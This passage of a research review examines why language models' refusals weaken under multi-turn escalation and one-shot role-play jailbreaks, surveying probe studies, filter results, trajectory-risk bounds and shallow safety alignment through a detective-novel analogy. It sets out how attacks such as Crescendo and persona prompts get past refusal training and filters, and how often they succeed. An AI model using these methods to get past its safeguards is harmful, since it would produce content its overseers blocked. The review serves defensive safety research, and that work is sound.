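This pattern probably does not result from removing the system message from the framed requests, although that removal complicated the refusal figures for three of the models. Gemma received no system message in either condition but still scored 0.80 and 0.11 on the first test set. The pattern also appeared in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, in automatically generated role-play prompts, and in Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode on. In that mode, it still complied with about nine in ten framed harmful requests.

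Part of the signal at the request was bound to survive, which makes the strong score there less surprising. Information flows only forwards, so instructions that come after the request cannot affect its tokens. The whole frame can influence the start of the reply, which comes after everything else. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore do not claim to have found the point at which the signal is lost. They also note that a smaller average difference does not measure how much information about harm a better method could still recover.

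Their editing experiments add causal evidence that the model's internal states influence refusal. One edit restored refusal under role-play. The reverse edit, which removed the usual difference from plain harmful requests, made the model stop refusing in up to 96.8% of cases. But a related edit, meant to undo the effect of the scenario, also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so editing these states is an imprecise way to restore refusal.

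### Two different failures?

Taken together, the two studies suggest that the model registers the harm in one-shot role-play without acting on it, but registers less harm in gradual escalation. This is an inference across different models, attacks and methods, and neither study tested it.

The studies also looked at different parts of the conversation. Chowdhury and colleagues stopped at the point where the reply begins, while Bullwinkel and colleagues measured only the reply. Both found a weak signal at the last place they looked. Escalation might also leave a strong signal in the user's message, which Bullwinkel and colleagues did not measure, and that signal might fade later. The two attacks would then fail in much the same way.

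*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined one-shot attacks both at the end of the prompt and during the reply. A well-known persona prompt suppressed the refusal signal at the end of the prompt but left the harm signal intact. Both signals were strong while the model wrote its harmful answer, apparently too late to stop it. This supports the contrast with Crescendo, where the harm signal was weak during the replies.

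In the same study, a method that rewrites a request until it succeeds produced single messages with a weak harm signal at the end of the prompt, so an attack does not need several turns to lower the signal. The signal may depend on how openly the text states its purpose, and a gradual story is only one way to leave that purpose unstated.

The strongest evidence against the contrast comes from *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026), which tested three small open models with Crescendo and two other multi-turn methods. One of these, ActorAttack, is the closest of the three to storytelling because it approaches its goal through a network of fictional actors. The paper measured the harm signal at the end of each user message and tested how well the signal separated conversations with harmful goals from those with harmless ones.

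The separation improved as the conversations went on, especially for Crescendo and ActorAttack. It was usually best with the full conversation history and worse with only the latest message. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks do not work by suppressing the model's representation of harm. They found only a weak relation between the harm signal and a second signal that separated successful attacks from failed ones. A conversation could therefore register as harmful without triggering a refusal, which would make escalation look much more like one-shot role-play.

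They ran no experiments that changed the model's internal states, so they can't say what caused the attacks to succeed. They suggest that later messages may state the harmful aim more openly, which would make them easier to separate. Their best-performing direction came from comparing attack conversations with ordinary dialogues, so it may partly have learned the style of the attacks. A small but consistent difference can also separate two groups well and still have little effect on the reply.

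| Study | Attack | Where measured | What happened to the harm signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Crescendo | Final reply | Usually fell as more history was included |
| Husieva and Alvarez | Three multi-turn methods | End of each user message | Became easier to detect in later turns |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | One-shot role-play | Request and start of reply | Strong at the request, weak at the start of the reply |
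| Chua and colleagues | One-shot persona prompt | End of prompt and reply | Strong at both |

The two multi-turn results can both be true. Husieva and Alvarez got their most consistent results from a direction learned from multi-turn conversations, while a direction learned from single prompts was less reliable. The Microsoft probes were trained only on single exchanges, so a long conversation may contain the harm signal in a form they do not detect. The evidence shows that a detector trained on single exchanges does not identify escalated replies as harmful, but it does not establish that the model registers less harm. The detector's failure alone could explain why circuit breakers miss these replies.

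### An experiment that could settle it

A proper test would measure both kinds of attack in one model, at the same points and with the same method. Using the detective novel as harmless material, researchers could train a model to refuse to reveal its ending but let it discuss the ending of another novel. They could then pair each conversation about the protected novel with one about the unprotected novel that has the same structure and length. Comparing the measurements within each pair would show how strongly the model registers that an ending is forbidden.

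The researchers would compare four routes to the murderer's name:

- a direct question
- the ghost at the inquest, in one message
- the five-turn scene with the cook
- a direct question after four turns about gardening

The gardening conversation is the missing control for length, and Husieva and Alvarez used a similar one. For each route, the researchers would measure the difference between the twins at the end of the last user message, at the start of the reply and in the reply itself. They would need to train any probe on long harmless stories as well as single prompts, so that it did not misclassify unfamiliar text as harmless.

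If the two attacks exploit different faults in the model, the signal for the ghost's request should be strong in the user's message and weak at the start of the reply. In the cook's scene, the signal should already be weak in the last user message, while after the gardening conversation it should still be strong there. If it is also weak after the gardening conversation, a long history alone may weaken it. If the signal is strong in the cook's last message but weak at the start of the reply, escalation and one-shot role-play exploit the same fault.

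The researchers could then restore the missing signal at different points, one at a time. If the model fails to register that the cook's answer is forbidden, restoring the signal in the last user message should make it refuse. If the model registers this but does not act on it, that edit should have little effect, and only restoring the signal at the start of the reply should make it refuse.

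## Is it the turns or the accumulated text that weakens refusal?

By the time the assistant names the murderer at turn five, the user has split the request across several messages, choosing each one in light of the last reply to steer towards a single goal. The model's input now contains a whole scene, much of it written by the model. The split request, the accumulated text and the user's steering might each weaken refusal, and an ordinary multi-turn test changes all three at once. The studies that come closest to separating them mostly use material other than fiction.

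### The same content in one message or several

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect of splitting a request into turns. The researchers prepared harmful requests that a user could send as either one long message or several short ones, with nearly the same wording. They used a word-substitution code rather than stories. In their harmless example, "write an academic paper" becomes "build an interesting birdhouse", and the user supplies the key to decode it.

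The researchers tried 382 cases on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, labelled the results by hand and set aside the ambiguous ones. On average, the requests succeeded 21.0% of the time when sent in one message and 24.1% when spread over several. Where the model understood the request, the rates were 28.7% and 36.1%.

The averages are close, but the two forms often succeeded on different requests. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful requests worked only when split across several messages, and 8.3% worked only as a single message. For GPT-3.5, a third worked only as a single message, and none worked only when split. GPT-3.5 understood 25.0% of the single-message requests and 16.7% of the split ones, so it may have lost track of the pieces. Among requests that a model understood in both forms, nearly all of those that succeeded in only one form succeeded when split.

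These percentages come from only about 48 cases per model, and the Opus figures would fit five and one out of twelve successes. If the two forms worked equally well, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Gibbs and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, so some cases might have come out differently on a second try.

The effect of dividing a coded request also depended on whether it asked for a reply in code. When it did, and the model understood it, division raised the success rate from 38.6% to 54.1%. When the request asked for an ordinary reply, the rate rose only from 22.9% to 26.7%. Models answer stories in plain language, so the smaller increase is more relevant here. In the divided conversation that the paper prints, the model's early replies mostly ask for the missing pieces, so nothing like the cook's scene builds up. The experiment is therefore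 a fairly clean test of division, but it can't show what the model's own text contributes.

*DailySafe* (2026) found similarly mixed effects in everyday safety situations with no coded requests. Its researchers merged the user's messages and images from each conversation into one request and compared 16 models on both versions. The averages on the two main measures changed by only 1.21 and 2.07 percentage points. On one of those measures, seven models scored higher with the merged request and nine scored lower. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 9.40 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 6.50. Merging also removed the model's intermediate replies, so the two versions differed in more than the number of messages.

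Dividing a request can therefore change the outcome for a particular model and request, but neither study found a large effect on average.

### When filters see the whole conversation

An obvious remedy for a request that arrives in pieces is a filter that can read them all. Gibbs and colleagues tested two filters, an existing tool called NeMo Guardrails and a simpler one of their own. Each ran on either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and flagging any one message was enough to block the conversation.

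| Filter | Missed: one message | Missed: several messages, each read alone | Missed: several messages, whole conversation visible | Harmless coded requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo, GPT-3.5 | 50% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 0% |
| NeMo, GPT-4 | 51.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.1% |
| Own filter, GPT-3.5 | 27.2% | 5.2% | 17.5% | 6.4% |
| Own filter, GPT-4 | 14.1% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

With GPT-3.5, both filters missed more attacks when they were given the whole conversation. With GPT-4, neither missed any of the divided attacks, but NeMo caught them all because it blocked nearly everything. The team's own GPT-4 filter blocked far fewer ordinary harmless requests, but it still blocked 35.7% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as a question about preventing domestic abuse.

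Gibbs and colleagues suspect that the filters often react to harmful-looking words without properly interpreting the request. Reacting to words can work on a divided code, because the key spells out the original words somewhere. It would not help with the scene between the cook and the constable, which contains no forbidden word until the murderer's name appears, so a filter would have to detect that the list of suspects was shrinking.

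### Is it the amount of text?

Ha and colleagues found that multi-turn jailbreaks often keep their effect when rewritten as a single message. Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted a Crescendo history into one message, and their probe readings barely changed. Both results suggest that the content of the input matters more than the number of messages.

Length alone is a poor explanation, though. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave harmful tasks to AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out work) and padded the input with up to 200,000 tokens of other text. With random tokens as padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% with the longest padding, according to the paper's abstract, or to half the original rate, according to its results section. GPT-5 refused most requests throughout.

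Grok's lower refusal rate did not make it more useful to an attacker, because with that much padding it could no longer complete even the harmless tasks. The padding in these runs also came after the task, whereas a conversation history comes before the latest request. The changes appeared only after several thousand tokens or more, which is longer than many five-turn scenes. The volume of text therefore probably doesn't explain what the model does at turn five of the kitchen scene.

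### A user who keeps asking

A persistent user can weaken a model's refusals without telling a story. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had two copies of the same model talk to each other, one as the assistant and the other as a user with a fixed harmful goal. They tested three open models with two starting requests, and a safety classifier labelled every reply.

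Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, depending on the model and the request. By the sixth reply, the range was 38–61%, and by the 51st it was 15–44%. The conversations continued after a failure, so the later figures include models that had already produced an unsafe reply. These figures don't show how many models failed for the first time late in a conversation.

As one set of conversations went on, the classifier rated more of the user's messages as safe, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. An increase in openly harmful messages therefore can't explain the decline. The conversation history might explain it, since it still contained the earlier demands and any concessions the model had made. But a mild message can also pursue a harmful goal indirectly, and the classifier may have missed that. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of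 length, repetition and the model's earlier replies.

### Influence without a forbidden goal

Another way to study the history is to remove the forbidden goal. *Bad company corrupts good morals* did this with 300 bleak narratives. A hundred were adapted from real homicide cases, and the rest described everyday wrongs such as deception and invasions of privacy. The researchers gave ten models multiple-choice questions about moral judgement, with and without narratives placed before the questions, and compared the answers.

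Accuracy fell by 12–31% on average. After the homicide narratives, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy dropped from 60% to 49% and Mistral-7B's from 53% to 39%. Nemotron-49B hardly changed. Some other models became over-defensive and judged harmless everyday behaviour to be wrong, so a dark story does not always make a model more permissive.

The baseline had no story at all, so some of the drop in accuracy could come from having more text to read. A neutral story of the same length would have been a better control. A further test partly addresses this, because first-person narratives lowered accuracy more than third-person versions with the same meaning, and length can't easily explain that difference. Still, getting a moral question wrong is different from complying with a harmful request, and the models did not help write these stories.

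Reading can also change the opinions that models state. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models up to 80,000 words of political writing and compared their answers to 51 survey questions before and after. Grok 4 changed its stated position in 27.2% of cases and GPT-5 in 13.5%.

In a separate experiment, models debated each other for ten rounds about moral dilemmas and about requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse. GPT-5 changed its position in 54.7% of cases. The topics differed from those in the reading experiment, so the gap between 13.5% and 54.7% doesn't measure the effect of having an opponent. When one model tried to persuade another, stated positions changed early, while the models' chosen actions kept changing as the rounds went on. Testing only a model's stated views could therefore miss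 later changes in its actions.

*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied growing pressure in simulated mental-health conversations. GPT-5.2 played 50 virtual patients, each of whom talked to three models for up to 20 turns. The patients wanted comfort, not forbidden information. A conversation ended and counted as a failure if the model broke a limit set in advance, for example by promising that everything would certainly be fine or taking on the role of a therapist.

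When the patients followed a fixed path of growing pressure, the models failed in 87.3% of conversations, on average at turn 9.21. When the patients adapted to each reply and pressed on any sign of weakness, the models failed in 88%, on average at turn 4.64. Adapting made failures come sooner but not noticeably more often, although rates this high left little room for an increase. In both versions, guarantees made up about half of the failures.

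These patients had no harmful goal but were designed to be persistent, so the study doesn't show that models fail without pressure. On the fixed path, the demands grew as the conversation got longer, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. GPT-5.2 also wrote the patient profiles and judged the replies, though the team checked the conversations of 20 patients by hand.

### Drifting out of character

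Conversations can also change a model when the user isn't pushing for anything improper. Developers train chat models to behave as a helpful assistant, and in *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far three open models moved from that default character. They averaged the models' internal states when the models answered as themselves, and did the same when the models played some of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. A reply's position along the line through the two averages shows whether the model is responding much as usual or more like one of the theatrical roles.

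Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to their default character when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest user message, and much less on where the model was before. The latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. A history might therefore have its effect by leading to unusual requests, rather than by gradually loosening the model's character. But the two are hard to separate, because what a user writes next depends on the conversation so far.

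Models stayed close to their default character when asked to edit or tighten a text, but moved away from it when asked to write in a particular voice. In the detective novel, asking for a shorter kitchen scene would be an editing request, while asking for the cook's exact words could be a request for a voice. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar difference, with their factuality probe shifting much more after role-play than after an openly presented story.

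Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's distance from its default character is linked to harmful replies. They assigned a role and asked an unrelated question in the first turn, then asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the default, the more often the second was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered, as a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the default. The conversations had only two turns, used small open models and did not escalate gradually, so the results support only part of the explanation.

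A long conversation can restore refusal as well as weaken it, depending on what it contains. Models can also drift away from an assigned character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes earlier work in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its character within eight rounds of talking to itself. *Persistent Personas?* tested seven models in dialogues of more than 100 rounds and found that assigned personas faded and the replies became more like those of a model without one. In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, a single message gave Qwen a dishonest character, and it answered several improper questions. After some ordinary requests for explanations, its internal state returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the runs.

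### What one long prompt can reproduce

These findings are partly good news for a defence trained on one-shot fiction. If much of the problem lies in the accumulated text, developers can put some of that text into a single training prompt. For example, they could write a long scene with a strong first-person voice and end it with a request that makes sense only in light of the scene. This should cover more than a short role-play frame does.

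But a user can't include text the model has yet to write in a single message. To send the whole kitchen scene at once, the reader would have to supply the cook's lines, including the step on the back stairs and the uneven walk. The reader doesn't know those details because they come from the assistant, and each one already reveals part of the ending. The same difficulty applies to the Crescendo histories that Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted into one message. These generally still worked, but the researchers don't consider them a practical jailbreak because the attacker would have to write the model's replies. The labels showing who wrote what hardly mattered there, so the model's replies probably matter because of the text they add, and even that text clearly affected the probe in only some conversations.

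Research on accuracy also suggests that the model's earlier replies matter. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that errors and habits of style can spread from a model's earlier replies to its later ones. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes how an early misreading of a task can keep skewing answers even after the user has supplied enough information to correct it. Leaving out the model's replies recovers much of the lost accuracy. Neither paper measured refusal, but a story may constrain later replies in a similar way. For example, once the cook has said that the step was uneven, the model can name only two suspects if it keeps the story consistent.

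The publisher knows the ending, so it could write the full scene, including the cook's lines, and train the assistant to refuse the last request. The assistant would then have practised refusing at turn five. It would have had no practice at turn three, when it could have kept all eight suspects plausible by having the cook say that a bad dream kept her awake.

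## Why does training on single prompts leave later turns uncovered?

A publisher can train its assistant to refuse at the end of one fully written kitchen scene, but readers will write other scenes. No developer can collect every conversation in advance, so refusal training has to carry over from the prompts in the training data to conversation histories nobody has seen yet. In *TRACE*, Li and colleagues (not the team that trained models against personas or the one at Scale AI) worked out how much a good training score on single prompts can guarantee about those histories, and what further conditions a guarantee would need. Their analysis covers multi-turn conversations in general and doesn't treat fiction separately.

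### Trajectory risk

Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the user's messages, and a₁, a₂ and so on the model's replies. Before it replies at turn t, the model reads

hₜ = (u₁, a₁, …, uₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, uₜ)

which is the conversation history followed by the newest message. The model then draws its reply aₜ at random, with probabilities that depend on hₜ, so the same history can lead to a safe reply on one run and an unsafe one on the next. Which replies are unsafe also depends on hₜ. A guest's name is harmless in a list of characters but gives away the ending when it completes the cook's sentence.

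Li and colleagues define trajectory risk, R, as the expected number of unsafe replies over T turns:

R = P(a₁ is unsafe) + P(a₂ is unsafe) + … + P(a_T is unsafe)

Suppose the chances of an unsafe reply in the five turns of the kitchen scene are 0, 0, 5%, 10% and 40%. Then R is 0.55, and a hundred such conversations would contain 55 unsafe replies on average. Fewer than 55 conversations might contain an unsafe reply, because some could have several. A multi-turn attack success rate usually counts conversations with at least one unsafe reply, so it can't exceed R.

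The model's replies help determine the conversation histories it later responds to. If the model writes that the cook heard a step on the back stairs, the reader can have the constable ask what kind of step it was. If the model has her blame a bad dream, that question makes no sense, and the reader has to try something else. A model trained only on single prompts never trains on histories shaped by its earlier replies, because every training input ends before the model has written anything.

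### How errors compound

Robotics researchers described a similar problem in imitation learning, where a learner trains to copy an expert's actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the usual theory assumes training and test inputs come from the same source, even though a learner's actions influence what it encounters next. In a racing game, one of their test tasks, an expert who always keeps to the track never demonstrates how to get back onto it, so a learner that slides onto the grass is in a situation it hasn't trained on and may well make another mistake.

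Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations an expert would reach. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, it would make about Tε of them over T steps. But the first mistake can come at any step, and the learner may then go wrong at every step that remains. The total can therefore approach T²ε, the worst case given by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

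This kind of growth occurs in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example with an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes. At an error rate of 1%, the formula gives about 0.52 mistakes over 10 steps and 1.86 over 20. Without compounding, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached, and adds the answers to the training data. After several rounds, the expected number of mistakes grows only in proportion to T, as long as the expert could recover quickly from any single mistake. The equivalent for a chat model would be to let it hold conversations and then supply a good reply at each turn. In the detective novel, recovery is only partly possible, because a careful assistant that took over at turn five could decline to finish the cook's sentence but couldn't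 take back the clue about the stairs.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) weakens the comparison by showing that a learner can often avoid quadratic growth in error without interactive feedback. The learner needs to train with the logarithmic loss, which is standard for language models, use the same parameters at every step, and be able to represent the expert's behaviour. The error then grows at most linearly if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. If the expert's choices vary, quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are recoverable.

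The guarantee from Foster and colleagues assumes that the learner has seen the expert's demonstrations from beginning to end. Single-prompt refusal data has no second turn, so the weakness at later turns may come more from having no examples of them than from small errors growing.

There is some direct evidence that language models make more mistakes after seeing their own. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history of that length, but errors in the history still made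 them less accurate.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models focus more on getting the task right than on continuing the text. They also found that the models' reasoning did not refer to the earlier answers. Adding numbers is very different from refusing a request, though, and a model writing a story has to use its earlier replies to keep the plot consistent.

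### What a good training score leaves open

Li and colleagues' negative result is that two models can have the same training loss on single prompts and still differ in trajectory risk by T, the largest possible difference.

The proof uses two models that respond identically to every prompt in the training data, so any loss computed from those prompts is the same for both. Suppose a user opens a conversation with a message longer than any training prompt. The history at every later turn contains that message, so no input to either model in the conversation matches a training prompt. One model could therefore reply safely at every turn while the other replies unsafely, which would give them risks of 0 and 10 over ten turns.

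Real models don't behave so arbitrarily. Training on one prompt changes weights that the model uses for all prompts, so a model that has learned to refuse the ghost at the inquest will probably refuse some similar requests too. The result shows only that the training loss can't establish how far those refusals extend. It also applies to training on complete conversations, since any set of them is finite, and to the method that Li and colleagues propose. Developers therefore need either a test on new histories or some justified assumption about how training generalises, but the result doesn't show that they must train on conversations.

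A similar gap can exist within a single reply. Preference training scores a model by comparing the probabilities it gives to a whole good reply and a whole bad one. Suppose the bad reply has two words and the model gives the first a probability of 50%. Training could lower that to 1% and shift the difference to the opening of the good reply, which would improve the score by at least log 50, or about 3.9. But the second word could still be 99% likely after the first, so if a conversation later led the model to write the first word, the training would have done nothing to prevent the second.

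### Small risks over many turns

Even a low chance of failure adds up if it recurs. Suppose that, as long as the model hasn't yet failed, its chance of failing at the next turn is always at least p. To get through T turns safely, it has to survive each one, with a chance of at most 1 − p each time. The chance of at least one failure is therefore at least

1 − (1 − p)^T

With p = 2%, this comes to 18.3% over 10 turns and 33.2% over 20.

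The formula requires a risk of at least p at every turn, though the turns need not be independent. A slowly built story meets that condition only if p is close to zero, because the assistant has almost no chance of revealing the murderer when the reader asks for teacups and small talk. With p that small, the formula guarantees almost nothing.

For a story, it is more informative to use a separate chance of failure for each turn and multiply the chances of avoiding failure. Suppose the chances of failure at the five turns, given no earlier failure, are 0, 0, 5%, 10% and 40%. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60), or 48.7%, compared with 14.5% over the first four turns alone. Most of the risk comes from how far the story has escalated by turn five, and only a little from the number of turns. The simple formula better describes a user who keeps making much the same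 request.

Twenty separate conversations with a 2% chance each also give a 33.2% chance of at least one success. So compounding is a good reason to report the attempt budget, but it doesn't explain why one long conversation would be more dangerous than many short ones.

### When single-prompt training can carry over

Li and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training on single prompts puts a limit on risk in later turns. The result compares the trained model with the "base" model, meaning the same model before this extra round of safety training.

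The comparison works token by token. At some points in a reply, certain next tokens would be unsafe, such as the murderer's name at the end of the cook's sentence. Let Q be the total probability that a model gives to unsafe tokens at such a point. The proof pairs risky points in a conversation with points in the training data where the request conveys the same harmful intent. The limit then depends on four quantities:

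- **Suppression (Δ):** at the training points, training has reduced Q to at most e^(−Δ) of its old value. With Δ = 2, that is 13.5%.
- **Slack (ε):** Q may differ between a training point and the conversation point paired with it. The trained model's Q can be up to e^ε times higher in the conversation, and the base model's Q up to e^ε times lower.
- **Coverage (ρ):** the share of the base model's risk that lies at points with a suitable training partner.
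- **Leakage (L):** the total amount by which training has increased Q at all the other points.

The remaining term, B, is the risk budget. To calculate it, a researcher would run the attack against the trained model over many conversations, add up the Q that the base model would have had at each risky point in a conversation, and average the totals.

At a covered point, the trained model's Q is at most e^ε times its value at the training point. That value is at most e^(−Δ) times the base model's Q at the same training point, which is in turn at most e^ε times the base model's Q in the conversation. Multiplying the three factors gives e^(2ε − Δ). The covered share of the budget shrinks by that factor, the uncovered share stays as it was, and any leakage comes on top:

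R ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))]B + L

Some invented values show how the terms interact:

| Coverage ρ | Suppression Δ | Slack ε | Leakage L | Limit on R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 31% of B |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 49% of B |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 100% of B |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 75% of B |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2B | 69% of B |

Slack counts twice, so ε = 1 cancels a suppression of 2 and the formula gives no guaranteed reduction. Stronger suppression can't make up for poor coverage. With ρ = 0.8, a fifth of the budget remains even if training removes all the risk from the rest.

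Increasing coverage also increases the slack, ε. A researcher could pair two points only if the part of the reply already written is identical in both. The slack would then reflect only the effect of the earlier dialogue, but few points in a real conversation would have a partner. Looser matching covers more points, but the paired points are less similar, which raises ε.

No one has yet derived a usable safety guarantee from the formula. Li and colleagues did not estimate coverage, slack or leakage for any model. They also warn that B is not the risk of running the base model, because it is calculated from conversations that the trained model produced. Halving B therefore doesn't prove that training halved the risk. B can also exceed the number of turns, because it sums probabilities over many tokens. If B were 4, a limit of 49% of B would allow nearly two unsafe replies per conversation,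 so every conversation could still contain one.

The formula can describe how single-prompt training might fail to carry over to later turns. It also shows that such training could in principle be enough. The multi-turn attacks Li and colleagues ran on their own trained models suggest some transfer.

### Which terms would a slowly built story worsen?

Nobody has measured these quantities for fiction, so applying them to stories is an interpretation. The most likely problem is that a story can keep the intent of a forbidden request while changing almost everything else the model reads. By turn five, the forbidden answer may also be the most natural next line.

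Suppose the publisher has trained its assistant against the ghost's request at the inquest, and treat the murderer's name as a single token. Before training, the assistant gives the name with a probability of 50% when speaking as the ghost and 60% when finishing the cook's sentence in the kitchen scene. Training lowers these to 6.8% and 30%, so suppression at the ghost's request is 2. The trained assistant is 4.4 times likelier to give the name in the kitchen scene than at the inquest, so ε must be about 1.5. Twice that is 3, which is more than the suppression, and the formula would allow the probability in the kitchen scene to reach 160%. The formula therefore guarantees nothing about the kitchen scene, even though training halved the probability there.

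In this harmless case, the publisher could measure the slack directly by checking the name's probability in both settings before and after training. This is much harder for a real harmful request, because many different words could begin an unsafe answer and someone has to decide which ones count.

Coverage is probably weakest in the middle of the story. Suppose a publisher has trained a model to keep a murderer's name secret, and a reader tries to extract it through a story. At turn five, the reader wants the name, and the training data contains many requests for it. At turn three, a constable in the story asks only what kept the cook awake, but the answer would rule out half the household. A publisher who thinks of the secret as a name may never have written a training prompt that asks for such a clue. Training on one-shot fiction adds more prompts that match the last turn, but not necessarily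 any that match the earlier ones.

The proof also assumes that every unsafe reply contains at least one token that counts as unsafe. In a story, whether this holds depends on how carefully someone has drawn up the list of unsafe tokens. "Uneven" is an ordinary word that gives something away only because two of the remaining suspects walk with a stick. If the list contains only the eight names, the assistant can reveal most of the ending without using any of them.

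Leakage might come from efforts to prevent over-refusal. Developers often add harmless stories to the training data and reward the model for continuing them. This could also make the model more likely to continue a story that has moved into forbidden content, though the harmless examples might just as easily teach it to distinguish the two kinds of story. Suppression is the only term that a story does not affect, because it describes only what happened at the training points. A developer who looks only at suppression could therefore see excellent results while every other term got worse.

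### Why comply rather than refuse?

Poor coverage explains why refusal training might have little effect at turn five, but not why the model then complies. A model in an unfamiliar context could just as well refuse too much, as some personas in long dialogues did. Several other explanations may account for why it complies instead.

#### Refusal in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. They tested Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, both now old. On a set of 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. They also found that a few opening words produced most of the effect of safety training in models that hadn't received it. When they started those models' replies with "I apologize, but I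 cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma.

Qi and colleagues also compared each safety-trained model's predictions over the course of a harmful answer with those of the same model before safety training. The predictions differed a great deal for the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers supplied a long enough beginning of a harmful answer, the trained models completed it more than half the time.

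Qi and colleagues' explanation resembles the one about the racing game. People who write example refusals don't normally start with a harmful answer and then switch to refusing, so the training data contains no recoveries. If the model always opens with a refusal in later training, it also never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, where it could learn to stop. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds a mechanical reason. An early token influences everything after it and so receives training signal from the whole reply, while a late token receives much less. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a defence for multi-turn conversations, takes it as established that safety training is shallow in this sense.

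The weakness Qi and colleagues described, that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, does not fully explain why stories work. Each turn begins a new reply, so the model gets a new chance to refuse in its first few words, and something about the story must keep it from refusing there. In the small Crescendo experiment with a swear word, removing an earlier turn sharply changed how the reply was likely to begin, so the earlier turns were already affecting the reply at its first word. DERTA addressed the weakness Qi and colleagues described, yet human testers still broke it on most tasks, which suggests that training a model to refuse deeper into a reply is not enough by itself.

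#### The pull to stay consistent

A story gives the model a reason to continue, because a refusal in the middle of the cook's sentence would break the scene and disappoint the reader. Some tests count this consistency as a skill. *MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark for multi-turn conversations, includes cases in which a model has established that a character is honest or that a treasure lies in the mountains, and must not contradict itself later. Developers who want good scores therefore have an incentive to strengthen the habit. But the benchmark also covers moral judgements, so a model that has called lying wrong should maintain that position. Consistency can therefore support or undermine refusal, depending on what the model has already written.

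*Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) found that models complied more often when the assistant had accepted an earlier request. It gave eight models conversation histories containing invented assistant replies, then asked the same ambiguous cybersecurity questions. The models complied in 67 of 160 cases after a refusal and in 123 after the assistant had accepted a related request. They complied in 108 when the accepted request was unrelated to the question, so the relation between the requests may explain only part of the increase.

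At least part of this gap comes from refusals making further refusals more likely, because the models were also less willing to answer after a refusal than when they received the question with no history. That would help explain why Crescendo removes refusals from the conversation. The gap is therefore not proof that one concession leads to another. The questions also involved no fiction, and the researchers wrote the earlier replies themselves.

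The closest evidence for fiction comes from *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which compared requests with and without a narrative on three small models and concluded that continuing a structured narrative weakens safety even without pictures. This supports the idea that narrative plays a role, but the comparison does not separate a model's tendency to keep a plot consistent from a narrative's other effects.

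If consistency is the main cause, models that reason before they reply might resist better, as they did in the running-total experiment. Reasoning did little to protect Qwen3-14B from one-shot role-play, but the model had no earlier replies to stay consistent with.

#### More chances to succeed

A simpler possibility is that conversations give users more attempts. Li and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, cite a finding by Yang and colleagues that trying different versions of a single-message attack recovers much of the advantage of multi-turn attacks. This explanation fits the tester who kept telling DERTA that it was all part of a game, but it fits the kitchen scene less well, because the reader never repeats a request and the assistant never refuses one before the last turn.

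#### How the explanations fit together

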